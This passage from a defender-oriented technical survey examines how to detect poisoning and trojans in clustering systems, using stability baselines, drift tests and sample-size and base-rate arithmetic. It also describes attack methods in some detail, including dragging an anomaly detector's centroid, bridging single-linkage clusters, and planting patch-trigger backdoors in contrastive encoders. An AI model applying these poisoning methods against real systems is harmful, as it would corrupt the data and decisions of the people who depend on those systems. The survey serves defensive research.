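*A Survey and Implementation of Performance Metrics for Self-Organized Maps* (Forest, Azzag and colleagues, 2020) defines two measures that avoid this problem. Quantisation error is the average distance between a record and the weight vector of its winning node. Topographic error is the share of records whose nearest and second-nearest nodes are not neighbours on the grid.

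Suppose a map has three nodes in a row, with weights 0, 5 and 10, and the records are at 1, 4 and 9. Each record is 1 away from its nearest node, so the quantisation error is 1, and the topographic error is 0. Reversing the row to 10, 5, 0 changes neither error. If the order is 0, 10, 5, the quantisation error is still 1, but the records at 1 and 4 now have their two nearest nodes at opposite ends of the row, so the topographic error rises to 2/3. A defender needs both measures because a map can fit the data well and still be badly folded.

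*A Feature-Major Codebook for Memory-Efficient Sparse-Binary Self-Organizing Maps* (2026) scales a map of the medical literature to 1.05 million nodes. It reports the share of dead nodes, those that win no records, alongside both errors. A high share isn't necessarily suspicious. Geigel's main map tests had so many more nodes than records that at least 73% of the nodes must have been dead, and the share would have been even higher without the payload.

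De Bodt and colleagues used the bootstrap to find out how much such measures normally vary. They drew records at random from the dataset, with replacement, to make a new dataset of the same size, trained a map on it, and repeated this 100 times. They kept the starting weights fixed because their earlier simulations had shown that these matter much less for maps than the choice of records. On three artificial datasets, with strings of three, six or nine nodes, the standard deviation of the total squared error was between 1.4% and 8.9% of its mean. A change of a few per cent in that error may therefore be ordinary variation.

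They also counted how often two records ended up on the same or adjacent nodes. Their main example was a 7 × 7 map of 96 countries, based on seven measures such as inflation and population growth. On a map arranged at random, two countries would be this close about 18% of the time (9 nodes out of 49, ignoring the edges). Israel and Singapore were this close in 70% of the resamples that contained both, and Namibia and Uruguay in none. South Korea and Israel were close in 31%, which was not significantly different from chance. At this distance, 82.4% of all pairs had a significant result, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

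By contrast, the same test on more than 4,000 abalone shells gave results close to those of a random map. For most pairs, the user could not trust that two shells close together on one map would be close on the next. A defender could use such counts as a baseline for each pair. It would be odd for Namibia and Uruguay to share a node, but two shells moving apart on the abalone map would be little evidence of a trojan.

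### Stable does not mean correct

*Clustering Stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) defines the instability of a clustering algorithm as the expected distance between its clusterings of two samples from the same source. This distance can be the share of records that disagree under the best matching of groups, which is 1 minus ACC. K-means results can vary through jittering, where a new sample shifts the centroids slightly and records near a boundary change sides, or through jumping, where a different start leads to a different local minimum and whole groups split or merge. Von Luxburg suspects that jumping usually matters more.

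Many people choose the number of clusters by looking for the most stable result, on the theory that real groups will keep reappearing. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, by Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, argues against this. It proves that an algorithm that finds the best solution in the limit of large samples will be stable whenever that solution is unique, whether or not the groups are real. For example, numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 contain no groups, but k-means is stable on them for every k because its only best solution is to cut the interval into k equal slices.

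Another of their examples has numbers spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, with k set to 3. The algorithm has to split one interval, and it can split either equally well, with centres at 2, 13 and 15 or at 1, 3 and 14. The result is unstable, which seems to show that 3 is the wrong number. But if the second interval holds slightly more of the data than the first, splitting it becomes the best solution and the instability disappears, even though 3 is still the wrong number.

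von Luxburg considers part of this result an artefact, because real k-means often gets stuck before it finds the best solution. Given two well-separated, bell-shaped groups and k = 3, real k-means with suitable random starts splits one group about half of the time and the other group the rest of the time, so the instability does reveal that k is too large. Von Luxburg is "cautiously optimistic" about using stability to choose k, at least when there are around ten compact groups and not a hundred. This is a reasonable defence of the method for choosing k, but it does not make stability evidence that a particular clustering is right.

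In *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space*, Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026) generated several versions of a dataset with 2,000 records, six variables and no groups, and ran k-means repeatedly on each. When the values were fully random, the average ARI between runs was 0.33. When the variables were correlated, so that the data formed one elongated cloud, every run cut the cloud into the same two halves and the average ARI was 1.00.

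A defender therefore can't clear a suspect program by running it several times and getting the same answer, because a trojan that makes the same change every time also gives stable results. Instability isn't a reason for suspicion either, since the random data had plenty of it. Stability does, however, determine how sensitive a comparison can be. An ARI of 0.9 would be remarkable on the elongated cloud, whereas 0.3 would be ordinary on the random data.

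### Building a null distribution

The defender can measure normal variation directly by running a clean learner many times and calculating the same statistic for each run. The resulting spread is the null distribution, meaning the results to expect if the suspect is no different from a clean learner. If N clean runs are available, the simplest test is to rank the suspect among them:

p = (1 + number of clean runs at least as extreme as the suspect) / (1 + N).

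*Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) studies the reasoning of language models, not trojans, but its clustering results show how much ordinary runs can vary. It ran k-means with four clusters from 50 random starts, each time assigning a separate set of 251 records to the clusters. The largest cluster's share of those records averaged 79.9% and ranged from 71.3% to 82.1%. If a suspect program put 60% in its largest cluster, p would be 1/51, or about 2%, because no clean run was that low. That figure doubles if the defender would have been equally surprised by a high share. A share of 75% would be unremarkable because it is within the range of the clean runs.

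Ranking is safer here than the rule of two standard deviations, because k-means can reach different solutions from different random starts, and the results needn't follow a bell curve. The standard deviation was 3.7 points, so anything up to 87.3% would pass under that rule, although no clean run exceeded 82.1%.

The same method works for whole clusterings. The defender pools the suspect with the clean runs, calculates each run's average ARI with all the others, and checks whether the suspect's average is unusually low. *Do Waders, Swimmers, and Divers Exist?* (2026), a study of theme park visitors, used a similar average over 300 restarts to measure stability. A hundred runs make 4,950 pairs, but many pairs share a run, so the defender still has only a hundred runs' worth of evidence.

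The clean runs should vary in the same ways the suspect might have varied without a trojan. If the suspect's seed is unknown, the clean runs should use different seeds, and if it was trained on a different sample of records, they should use different samples too. Too little variation causes false alarms, and too much hides real trojans. Von Luxburg describes a similar trade-off in stability research, where small changes to the data produce trivial agreement and large ones destroy the structure. There is also no general rule for how many records are enough. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) showed that, without strong assumptions about the data, no bound can be guaranteed on the gap between stability measured on a finite sample and the true stability.

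Whether a result is unusual also depends on the settings. *Mapping Gene Expression to an Interpretable Semantic Space* clustered 121,894 lung cells with 1,000 random seeds for each combination of settings, and chose a combination partly because its runs agreed. With the chosen settings, 983 of the 1,000 runs produced six clusters. A suspect run that produced a different number would be unusual (p = 18/1,001, or 1.8%), but only if it used the same settings.

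More clean runs allow a stricter test. With 50 clean runs, the p-value cannot fall below about 2%, and reaching 0.1% takes 999. A defender who checks many statistics needs a stricter threshold, because 20 independent checks at the 5% level give a clean learner a 64% chance of failing at least one. Dividing the threshold by 20 lowers that chance to about 5%, but requires at least 399 clean runs.

The defender can also check which records moved. Jittering affects records near a boundary, while jumping rearranges whole groups and usually changes the sum of squared distances. Neither would move 20 records out of the middle of a k-means group and leave their neighbours and the centroids in place. Such a change barely affects ARI, but it could still be very strong evidence of a trojan if the defender examines individual records.

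All of this requires a learner that the defender trusts. Even then, like any clean rerun, it reveals almost nothing about a trojan in the training data.

### When the data themselves change

Often the defender has only last month's results to compare with this month's, and the data have changed in between, which is called drift. Customers, malware and sensors all change for reasons unrelated to an attack on the model.

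Several methods detect drift without labels by testing whether new inputs come from the same distribution as old ones. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) reviews the main types. One type trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones. If the classifier does much better than guessing, the data have changed. Others measure the distance between the two distributions. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, uses the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.

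Another approach is statistical process control, which factories have long used to monitor production. The user sets limits from a normal period and investigates any measurement outside them, much as with a null distribution. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to very large datasets at American Express, where much of the difficulty is controlling false alarms. They report that their version detects more real drift than earlier methods when computing time is limited.

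These detectors can show that the inputs have changed, but not whether the change matters. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) adds that they miss attackers who keep the statistical profile of the inputs the same, as fraudsters do when they imitate legitimate transactions. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated drift in lending data. When only the true outcomes changed, every label-free monitor gave readings identical to those before the change. This was inevitable because the monitors use only the inputs and the model's predictions, and the paper presents the result as a check that its software works. The data for 2013 was already rated "critical" before the simulation added any drift, so a critical rating could not have revealed an attack on that data.

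Checking for input drift is most useful to a defender when combined with the cluster assignments. If the assignments have changed but the inputs apparently have not, the cause is more likely to be the learner or its settings. If both have changed, drift explains the result just as well as a trojan does. This method can miss triggers, because a handful of records that carry one may be too few to register as drift.

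### How many records a test needs

Suppose a clean learner puts 10% of new records in a certain group and the suspect puts 11% there. The number of independent records needed on each side to detect the difference is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so one clean learner in twenty will fail the test. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With shares of 0.10 and 0.11, n is 7.84 × 0.1879 / 0.0001, or about 14,700. The value of n depends heavily on the size of the difference.

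| Share rises from 10% to | Records needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 15% | 680 |
| 12% | 3,800 |
| 11% | 14,700 |
| 10.5% | 57,700 |

Geigel's test runs on the KEGG data each had 42,730 ordinary records, enough to detect a change of one percentage point. The runs on the water treatment plant data each had 422. With 422 records on each side of a comparison, a share would have to rise from 10% to about 16.5% to be reliably detectable.

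The formula assumes that each learner is already fitted and assigns fresh records to fixed prototypes. If a learner refits on every run, extra records don't remove the variation from random starts. In the example with 50 starts, that variation was 3.7 points on the same 251 records. Detecting a shift of one point in the average share would take about 215 reruns on each side, however many records each run contained. Giving both learners the same inputs can reduce these numbers considerably, because the defender can then compare the learners record by record.

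### Why most alarms may be false

A test can meet all of these standards and still produce mostly false alarms if trojans are rare. Suppose an organisation checks 10,000 learners and 1 in 1,000 is compromised, an invented figure. If the test detects 80% of the trojans and wrongly flags 5% of the clean learners, it will flag 8 of the 10 compromised learners and about 500 of the 9,990 clean ones, so only 1.6% of the alarms are real.

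| Clean learners flagged | Trojans detected | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 500 | 8 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 80% | 100 | 8 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 10 | 8 | 44% |
| 5% | 5% | 500 | 0.5 | 0.1% |

A stricter threshold greatly reduces false alarms but requires more data. To tell 11% from 10% with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and the same power, the defender needs about 32,000 records in each sample. Repeating the test helps only if the innocent cause is unlikely to recur. An unlucky random start probably won't recur, but if the data have drifted, the second test will raise the same false alarm.

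The last row of the table is for a trojan that has no effect on ordinary input. The test flags learners with this trojan exactly as often as clean ones, so after an alarm, the chance that the learner is compromised is still 1 in 1,000.

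## Poisoned data that moves ordinary clusters

Unlike a trojan, plain poisoning usually aims to change how the learner groups ordinary records, so its effect appears in the output. A trusted copy of the learner would produce the same result from the same data, so the defender has to screen the data, look for oddities in the clusters, or compare them with a run from before the attack.

### How far added records move a mean

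Suppose a group has n records, and an attacker adds m records at a single spot, at distance d from the group's mean. Measure positions from the old mean, along the line towards the new records. The old records average 0 and the new ones are all at d, so

shift of the mean = (n · 0 + m · d) / (n + m) = md / (n + m).

With 1,000 ordinary records, adding 100 records at distance 11 from the mean moves the mean by 1. A single added record would have to be 1,001 away to do the same. An attacker can therefore use many records or distant ones, and a defender can count records and screen for outliers. This is why Geigel's k-means attack needed so many extra points. The shift is always smaller than the added records' distance from the mean, so if screening removes everything beyond a certain distance, no single batch can move the mean that far.

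The formula holds for a k-means centroid only as long as no other record changes group. In the six-point example, the right-hand centroid is at (10, 2). If an attacker adds one record at (22, 2), it joins the right-hand group and moves the centroid by 12/4, to (13, 2), while the left-hand group stays the same. If the new record is one unit further away, at (23, 2), the best grouping merges the two original clusters and gives the new record its own. This grouping has a sum of squared distances of 137.5, compared with 142.75 if the left and right groups stay separate.

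A program that starts from last month's centroids makes the same jump, but only when the new record is farther out, past (46, 2). It reassigns a record only when another centroid is nearer, so until then the right-hand centroid moves gradually with the new record. With the new record at (50, 2), the first pass moves the right-hand centroid to (20, 2). The old right-hand points are then nearer to the left-hand centroid, so they join its group, and the program ends with groups of six and one.

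A check of cluster sizes would catch the jump but not the slide, because the slide leaves every old record in its group. Jumps are also hard for the attacker to plan. Biggio and colleagues note that k-means depends so much on its starting point that nobody can reliably predict how it will respond to altered data.

### Dragging a centroid a little at a time

An attacker who can't move a mean far in one batch can try many small steps. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) studies this attack on a program that uses a single centroid to screen requests to a web server. The program stores the mean of past normal requests and a fixed radius. It accepts any new request within the radius and updates the mean, and it rejects the rest without learning from them. To get a particular hostile request accepted, the attacker sends requests just inside the radius,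 on the side nearest the hostile request, until the accepted region has moved far enough to include it. Outlier screening can't help here, because the program is itself an outlier screen and every poisoned request passes it.

The effort depends on whether the program discards old data. If it keeps everything, each poisoned request counts for less than the one before. After i poisoned requests and n initial ones, the displacement D, measured in radii, satisfies

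D ≤ ln(1 + i/n), so i ≥ n(e^D − 1).

The attacker's effort grows exponentially with distance, as Nelson and Joseph showed in 2006. But a program that never discards old requests is slow to follow real changes in traffic. If it keeps a fixed number n of requests and discards old ones, every poisoned request can move the mean by 1/n of a radius, so D is i/n. For n = 1,000, the attacker needs roughly the following numbers of poisoned requests.

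| Distance to drag the centroid | Requests needed if the program keeps all data | Requests needed if it keeps only 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 |
| 1 radius | 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,400 | 5,000 |

The first row matters most in practice because the 20 kinds of exploit that Kloft and Laskov tested lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the boundary. At those distances, keeping all the data gives hardly any extra protection.

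Changing the rule for discarding data doesn't help much either. The linear result holds, at least on average, whether the program discards a random request or an amount equal to the current mean, and Kloft and Laskov argue that discarding the oldest request is no safer. Discarding the request most similar to the new one preserves variety, but in simulations the centroid still moved at a steady rate, and faster when the data had more dimensions. On real web traffic, with 250 training requests, attackers succeeded after replacing between 2% and 35% of them.

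All of this assumes that the attacker sends every request. A real server also receives ordinary requests, which pull the mean back. In an earlier version of the same paper, Kloft and Laskov (2010) proved that if the attacker supplies a fraction ν of the requests to a program with a fixed window, the expected displacement never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. At that distance, the attacker's forward pull, which is proportional to ν, is balanced by the ordinary requests' backward pull of (1 − ν)D, where D is the displacement in radii. An attacker with 10% of the traffic can therefore expect to move the centroid at most 0.11 radii.

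The proof assumes that the program keeps accepting all ordinary requests while the region moves. Without that assumption, the defender needs to limit false alarms, meaning ordinary requests that the program rejects. With a limit of 0.5%, the cap for an attacker who controls 10% of the traffic rises only from 0.111 to 0.117 radii.

Kloft and Laskov calculated that the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit, and simulations agreed well with these predictions. For the easiest exploit, with a predicted threshold of 5.5%, the attack failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. For one of the hardest, with a threshold of 15.2%, it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

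Kloft and Laskov propose watching the false-alarm rate and stopping learning if it climbs too high, because as the accepted region moves, ordinary requests on the side it moves away from fall outside it. In their data the normal rate was 0.1%, and they found 0.5% a workable limit. This would stop a long drag, but a move of 0.06 radii might not push enough ordinary requests out to reach the limit. Comparison with an earlier run should also work if the defender keeps a fixed reference from before the attack. A defender who compares each day only with the day before would see a series of tiny moves, each well within ordinary variation.

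### Breaking clusters up and hiding inside them

Averaging dilutes the effect of each new record, but some clustering methods lack this protection. Single-linkage clustering starts with every record in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose closest members are nearest to each other. This produces a tree of merges, which the user cuts at some distance to get a set of clusters. Because only the closest members count, one record in the gap between two clusters can join them.

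Biggio and colleagues used such bridges in their poisoning attack. The attacker knew the data and the algorithm, and could place records anywhere within the smallest box enclosing the data.

| Data | Ordinary records | Most records added | Clusters before | Clusters after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, banana-shaped groups | 80 | 20 | 4 | about 7 to 14 |
| Malware, described by its web traffic | 475 | 25 | about 9 | about 20 to 25 |
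| Handwritten 0s, 1s and 6s | 990 | 10 | 3 | 100, the maximum allowed |

Bridges increased the number of clusters in these experiments because the program cut the tree wherever the result came closest to the original clustering. To separate two bridged clusters, it had to cut at a shorter distance, which broke up other clusters too. A real program wouldn't have the original clustering to compare against, so the damage could be worse.

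Adding two records to the digit data was enough to raise the number of clusters to 100. Almost none of these clusters mixed different digits, so the attack mainly split existing groups. The effect depended heavily on where the records were placed. When Biggio and colleagues added records at random to the malware and digit data, each one formed its own cluster and the grouping of the ordinary records did not change.

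A jump from 3 clusters to 100 is obvious without a statistical test, and the rise in the malware data would also be hard to miss for anyone who had an earlier count. Outlier screening is less promising. Poisoned points inside the box always pass a check of minimum and maximum values, and the first bridges in the digit data looked like the digits they connected. A check for isolated records in sparse regions might do better, but Biggio and colleagues didn't test any defences.

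Obfuscation is much harder to notice, because the attacker tries to keep the ordinary clusters intact. In the same paper, the attacker wanted 100 images of the digit 3 to join the cluster of 6s. Before any changes, the program correctly found four clusters. The attacker moved each 3 towards the nearest 6, up to a fixed limit. At small limits, the 3s broke into two or three clusters. At a limit of about 3 to 4 (in units where each of the 784 pixels runs from 0 to 1), the program found only three clusters. It put the 3s in with the 6s and grouped the other digits almost exactly as before. Many of the altered images still looked like 3s.

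Beyond a limit of 4, some of the 3s separated again. Biggio and colleagues explain that a few half-altered images had served as bridges for the rest, and that moving these images closer to the 6s removed the bridges. The attacker therefore has to get the size of the change about right.

A defender who compared only the ordinary records with an earlier run would find nearly perfect agreement and miss a successful obfuscation. Cluster sizes are more useful, since the cluster of 6s grew from 330 images to 430, or from 33% to 39% of the data. But if the attacker hid 5 images instead of 100, the change in size would be too small to reveal the attack, and the defender would have to examine the new members individually.

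### When one altered record moves others

The large effects on ordinary records described so far all left a conspicuous trace, such as many added records, a distant outlier or a sudden change in the number of clusters. Poisoning can also do a lot of damage without being visible, and the best example is in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*. Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019) altered one existing record, kept it from looking like an outlier by their own measure, and found that other, untouched records, which they call spill-over samples, changed cluster.

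They tested k-means and Ward's method. Ward's method builds a tree, as single linkage does, but merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the sum of squared distances. The counts below include the altered record.

| Method | Data | Size of the two clusters | Records that changed cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | Small digit images, 4 and 1 | 181 and 182 | 24 |
| Ward | Small digit images, 9 and 8 | 164 and 190 | 21 |
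| Ward | MNIST digit images, 4 and 1 | 192 and 208 | 11 |
| Ward | MNIST digit images, 3 and 2 | 176 and 224 | 2 |
| K-means | Measurements of wheat kernels | 79 and 61 | 2 |
| K-means | Hand postures | 209 and 191 | 5 |

The largest effects all occur with Ward's method, plausibly because one altered record can change an early merge and so move a whole branch of the tree into a different cluster.

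The k-means effects are small, probably because losing one record moves a group's centroid only slightly. When a record leaves a group of n records, the centroid moves away from it by the record's distance from the centroid divided by n − 1. In the group of 79 wheat kernels, removing a record 5 units from the centroid would move the centroid by only 0.06, and the boundary between the groups by about half of that. Only records almost on the boundary can cross it. Chhabra and colleagues prove that such crossings are possible for k-means, but the proof depends on a suitable record being close enough to the boundary, so it doesn't guarantee an effect on every dataset.

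The attack also requires two clusters that a straight line or flat surface can separate. The attacker doesn't need to know the algorithm, but does need the dataset, the clustering results and at least an approximate version of the distance measure. The most important condition is the definition of an outlier. For data with many features, Chhabra and colleagues score each feature of a record by its distance from the cluster centres, relative to the spread, and take the worst score. They require the altered record to look more typical than the most unusual 10% of the data. Because the features are scored separately, this method can miss strange combinations of ordinary values.

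It also missed that some of the altered images contained impossible pixel values, above 255 in the MNIST images and above 16 in the small digit images, which a simple range check should have caught. *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo, 2020) reported these values in a later comparison. The changes were also extensive, with 413 of 784 pixels altered in one MNIST image and 54 of 64 in one of the small images.

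The attack still worked when Cinà and colleagues clipped the pixels to the legal range. The largest count fell only from 24 to 21, and the MNIST count for 4 and 1 fell from 11 to 9. Clipping made no difference to the small image of a 9, which still moved 20 others, so it would have passed a range check.

Comparison with an earlier run looks more promising for the images than for the hand postures. If only these 24 images changed sides, the adjusted Rand index between the two clusterings would be about 0.75, a large drop for Ward's method, which has no random start. For the hand postures, the index would be about 0.95, which a different random start of k-means could easily explain. Cluster sizes would show less, since the hand postures would go from 209 and 191 to 204 and 196.

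But a defender who has the same data from before the attack could find the altered record by comparing the two files. In practice the new batch would also contain many innocent changes, so the defender would need to know how often an innocent change to one record moves 23 others. Chhabra and colleagues don't report this. If Ward's method often reacts this strongly to innocent changes in these images, the spill-over is evidence of a fragile clustering and only weak evidence of an attacker.

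### Poisoning with nothing but queries

Cinà and colleagues wanted an attack that would work on any clustering algorithm. Their attacker doesn't know which algorithm is in use, but can submit a dataset, see which records are grouped together, change the dataset and try again. The attacker was limited to 110 queries. The attack is "black box" only with respect to the algorithm, because the attacker has the data or a similar dataset.

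In the main tests, the attacker altered many records at once. The first test used 800 images of ankle boots and 800 of shirts, with between 1% and 60% of the boots altered, starting with those closest to the shirts. The second used images of aeroplanes, frogs and cars, after a neural network had converted them into features. The third used 1,400 newsgroup articles about baseball and gun politics, with up to 30% of one group altered. Cinà and colleagues measured the damage by adjusted mutual information, which is corrected for chance. It fell steadily for k-means, Ward's method and spectral clustering (which groups records using a graph of their similarities) as the alterations grew. K-means was more robust than spectral clustering on the images. Running several versions and keeping the one with the best-separated clusters did not protect the newsgroup data. On the clothing images, the attack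 also worked when the attacker had only a different sample from the same source.

Any test that compares the distribution of each feature with older data should detect an attack that alters 60% of a group, particularly since all the changes push towards the other group. If the attack altered only 1%, the test would probably fail, but the attack would also do less damage.

Cinà and colleagues then repeated the single-record experiments with much smaller changes. On the hand postures, they moved a total of 5 records, as the earlier attack had, but changed only one of the nine measurements, typically by 5 units. The earlier attack had changed all nine by up to 20. On the MNIST 3s and 2s, they moved 12 records instead of 2, while halving the largest permitted change and keeping the pixels within the legal range. Outlier and range checks that might have caught the earlier attack are therefore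 less likely to catch this one.

A company that offers clustering as a service could detect the attacker from the queries, because it would receive 110 nearly identical datasets from the same customer, which is easy to check for. This check doesn't work if the attacker can run a copy of the program privately.

### Recent detectors built on clustering

These attack studies date from 2006 to 2020, and those that targeted clustering altered datasets of at most a few thousand records, so they are a poor guide to how a large modern system would fare. Some newer work uses clustering to detect poisoned data. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification System* (2026) does this with labelled data, which makes the task much easier. Its training set has 85,511 short recordings in 12 classes, and an attacker has poisoned some of the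 recordings. The defence converts the recordings into learned representations, runs k-means on them and gives each cluster the label that most of its members have. It then discards every recording whose own label differs from its cluster's.

This filter needs labels, so it can't help someone who is clustering unlabelled customer records or malware. Even with labels, it would miss an altered record that has the same label as its new neighbours.

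*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) looks inside the trained model, because a poisoned example may produce a normal-looking output while activating different units in the network. The method records the last hidden layer's activity for each training example, compresses it, and divides the examples into two groups with k-means or hierarchical clustering. One group should contain the clean examples and the other the poisoned ones.

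This could in principle carry over to deep clustering if the defender can see the encoder, but plain k-means has no hidden layer to examine. Using two groups is also a weakness, because k-means with k = 2 will split clean data in two as well, so the defender needs another reason to think that one half is poisoned. A single altered record, like those of Chhabra and colleagues, would be unlikely to get its own group unless it were an extreme outlier.

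## Triggers that leave ordinary clusters in place

An attacker can plant a trojan in a deep clustering system by poisoning its training data. Ordinary images then keep their clusters, and only images that carry the trigger are put in the wrong one. There are no labels to falsify, so the attacker has to plant the trojan through altered images alone.

The most direct evidence comes from *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (October 2026), in which Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues planted trojans in image-clustering systems by adding small coloured patches to 5–20% of the unlabelled training images. "Hidden" refers to the behaviour of the trained system, although the patches are easy to see.

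### How a patch becomes a feature

Most of the experiments attack a method that *Contrastive Clustering* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced. The program makes two altered copies of every image, using random changes such as cropping, recolouring and flipping, and passes both through the same encoder. Two small networks then use the encoder's output. One turns it into a representation of the image, and training pulls the representations of the two copies together while pushing those of different images apart. The other gives the probability that the image belongs to each cluster, and training makes each cluster's membership the same for both sets of copies and different from that of the other clusters.

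For one copy of an image, the first part of the objective is

loss = −log [ exp(s/τ) / (exp(s/τ) + Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)) ],

where s is the similarity to the image's other copy, each sⱼ is the similarity to a copy of a different image in the same batch, and τ is a constant, here 0.5. A batch of 256 images gives 510 values of sⱼ. If they are all 0, raising s from 0.5 to 1 lowers the loss from 5.24 to 4.25. The encoder can achieve this by learning what a dog looks like however someone crops the photograph. It can also do so by recognising a coloured patch that survives in both copies, which is easier, because the patch always looks nearly the same.

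According to Zhou and colleagues, the clustering part of the objective then reinforces the patch. If images with the patch have similar representations, they also get similar cluster probabilities under both alterations, which this part of the training rewards. The explanation is plausible, but Zhou and colleagues didn't train a version without the clustering part to see how much it contributes. Li and colleagues built such a version for one of their own tests by removing that part and running k-means on the representations instead.

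Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) give better evidence that the patch has to survive in both copies. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, they attacked encoders that learn from unlabelled images and that other people then use for their own tasks. They pasted a patch on half the images in one category, such as Rottweilers, or 0.5% of a dataset with 100 categories. After training the encoder, they trained a simple classifier on its output using a few clean, labelled images. They then pasted the patch on 5,000 test images and counted how many the classifier wrongly put in the target category. For encoders trained by a method called MoCo v2, the average was 23 when clean and 461 when poisoned. When they let the patch appear in only one of the two copies during training, the count fell to 52.

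Poisoning had little effect on two older training methods that do not compare altered copies of images. With one, the number of misclassified images rose from 47 to 58. This is weaker support because classifiers built on those encoders were only about 20% accurate, compared with 50% to 60% for the newer methods, so the encoders may have been too poor to learn the association.

### Attacks on encoders since 2021

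Many deep clustering systems run k-means on the output of an encoder someone else trained, so a trojan in the encoder can carry over to the clusters. Saha and colleagues plotted the representations and found that patched images of all kinds lay close to the target category when the encoder was poisoned but were scattered when it was clean.

Three groups published attacks of this general kind within a few months in 2021. *BadEncoder* (2021) modified an encoder that had already been trained, so the attacker needed control of the model and not just some of its data. Classifiers that others built on the encoder inherited the trojan and stayed accurate on ordinary images. The attack also worked on a public encoder that OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. *CorruptEncoder* (2022) returned to poisoning images and reported much higher success than earlier attacks through data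 alone. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) assumed an attacker who poisons at most 0.5% of the data and knows neither the network's architecture nor the training method. According to *The Platonic Defense* (2026), recent work has concentrated on stealth, using invisible triggers and triggered images whose representations blend in with those of other images.

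Published success rates depend a lot on the conditions. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, tested six data-only attacks under the same conditions. They poisoned 1% of a set of small images and used four training methods. Chance was a success rate of about 10%. The attack of Saha and colleagues reached between 13% and 39%, and *CorruptEncoder* stayed at chance, apparently because it assumes that the target category is absent from the training data. BLTO, an attack from 2024, exceeded 90% with every training method, and the noisy alignment attack exceeded 88%.

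On a set of larger images, noisy alignment still reached about 85% or more, while Saha and colleagues' attack fell to chance. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the patch, which they kept the same size, so it covered much less of each larger image. In their own work, Saha and colleagues had used a 50 × 50 pixel patch on images of about that larger size, and the attack had worked.

In the tests by Dai and colleagues, the poisoned models' accuracy on ordinary images was usually within two percentage points of the clean model's. The exception was a classifier trained on the larger images with one training method and the patches of Saha and colleagues. It was 40.5% accurate on ordinary images, against 48.6% for the clean version, yet its trojan didn't work. Someone with labels could have noticed from the lower accuracy that something was wrong.

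### Results on contrastive clustering

Zhou and colleagues used three sets of photographs. ImageNet-10 and STL-10 each have 13,000 images in ten categories, and ImageNet-Dogs has 19,500 images of 15 breeds. Each category had its own trigger during training. In the tests, they added a different category's trigger to an image to draw it into the wrong cluster. The table shows clustering accuracy in per cent, first on ordinary images and then on images with triggers.

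| Training images poisoned | ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-Dogs | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 / 89.0 | 36.6 / 36.5 | 74.8 / 74.5 |
| 5% | 88.9 / 86.8 | 40.5 / 16.7 | 78.7 / 9.3 |
| 10% | 88.4 / 73.3 | 25.1 / 10.1 | 76.5 / 10.4 |
| 15% | 88.8 / 61.8 | 37.2 / 9.6 | 75.1 / 9.6 |
| 20% | 90.2 / 58.4 | 35.1 / 7.2 | 74.5 / 8.4 |

The patches hardly affect the clean model, so the damage comes from what the poisoned model learned rather than merely from the patch covering part of the picture. On ordinary images from ImageNet-10 and STL-10, the poisoned models perform about as well as the clean one, and sometimes better.

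Three of the STL-10 figures cannot be right under the usual definition of accuracy. With ten clusters and ten categories, the best pairing always matches at least 10% of the images, but the table lists accuracies of 9.3%, 9.6% and 8.4%. The pairing was likely fixed beforehand on ordinary images, which would also explain why normalised mutual information (NMI) was still 43.6% at 10% poisoning, when accuracy was only 10.4%. If most aeroplanes receive the same wrong trigger, they can move together into another cluster. Staying together keeps NMI up, but nearly all of them are wrong under the old pairing.

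The attack needs no labels in principle, but in these experiments Zhou and colleagues used the true categories to decide which images got which trigger. A real attacker would have to sort some images first, perhaps by eye. Poisoning a single category takes less sorting and does less damage. On ImageNet-10 it lowered accuracy on triggered images to 80.5%, compared with 73.3% when every category was poisoned, and accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%.

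The same poison also worked on three other contrastive clustering methods, each trained on ImageNet-10 with 10% of the images altered.

| Method | Clean model | Poisoned model, images with triggers |
|---|---|---|
| PCLC | 90.7 | 70.9 |
| SACC | 90.5 | 65.6 |
| VTCC | 89.4 | 28.8 |

The weakness is therefore not limited to one program. The trojans clearly work, but Zhou and colleagues give no accuracy for these three poisoned models on ordinary images, so it's unclear how well the trojans stay hidden.

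### The drop on dog breeds

One result in the main table doesn't fit. With 10% poisoning, accuracy on ordinary pictures of dogs fell from 36.6% to 25.1%. If the poison caused this, the trojan had a visible effect before any trigger arrived, which is the kind of sign most useful to a defender. These are all the scores on ordinary dog images, in per cent, including the adjusted Rand index (ARI).

| Training images poisoned | NMI | ARI | Accuracy |
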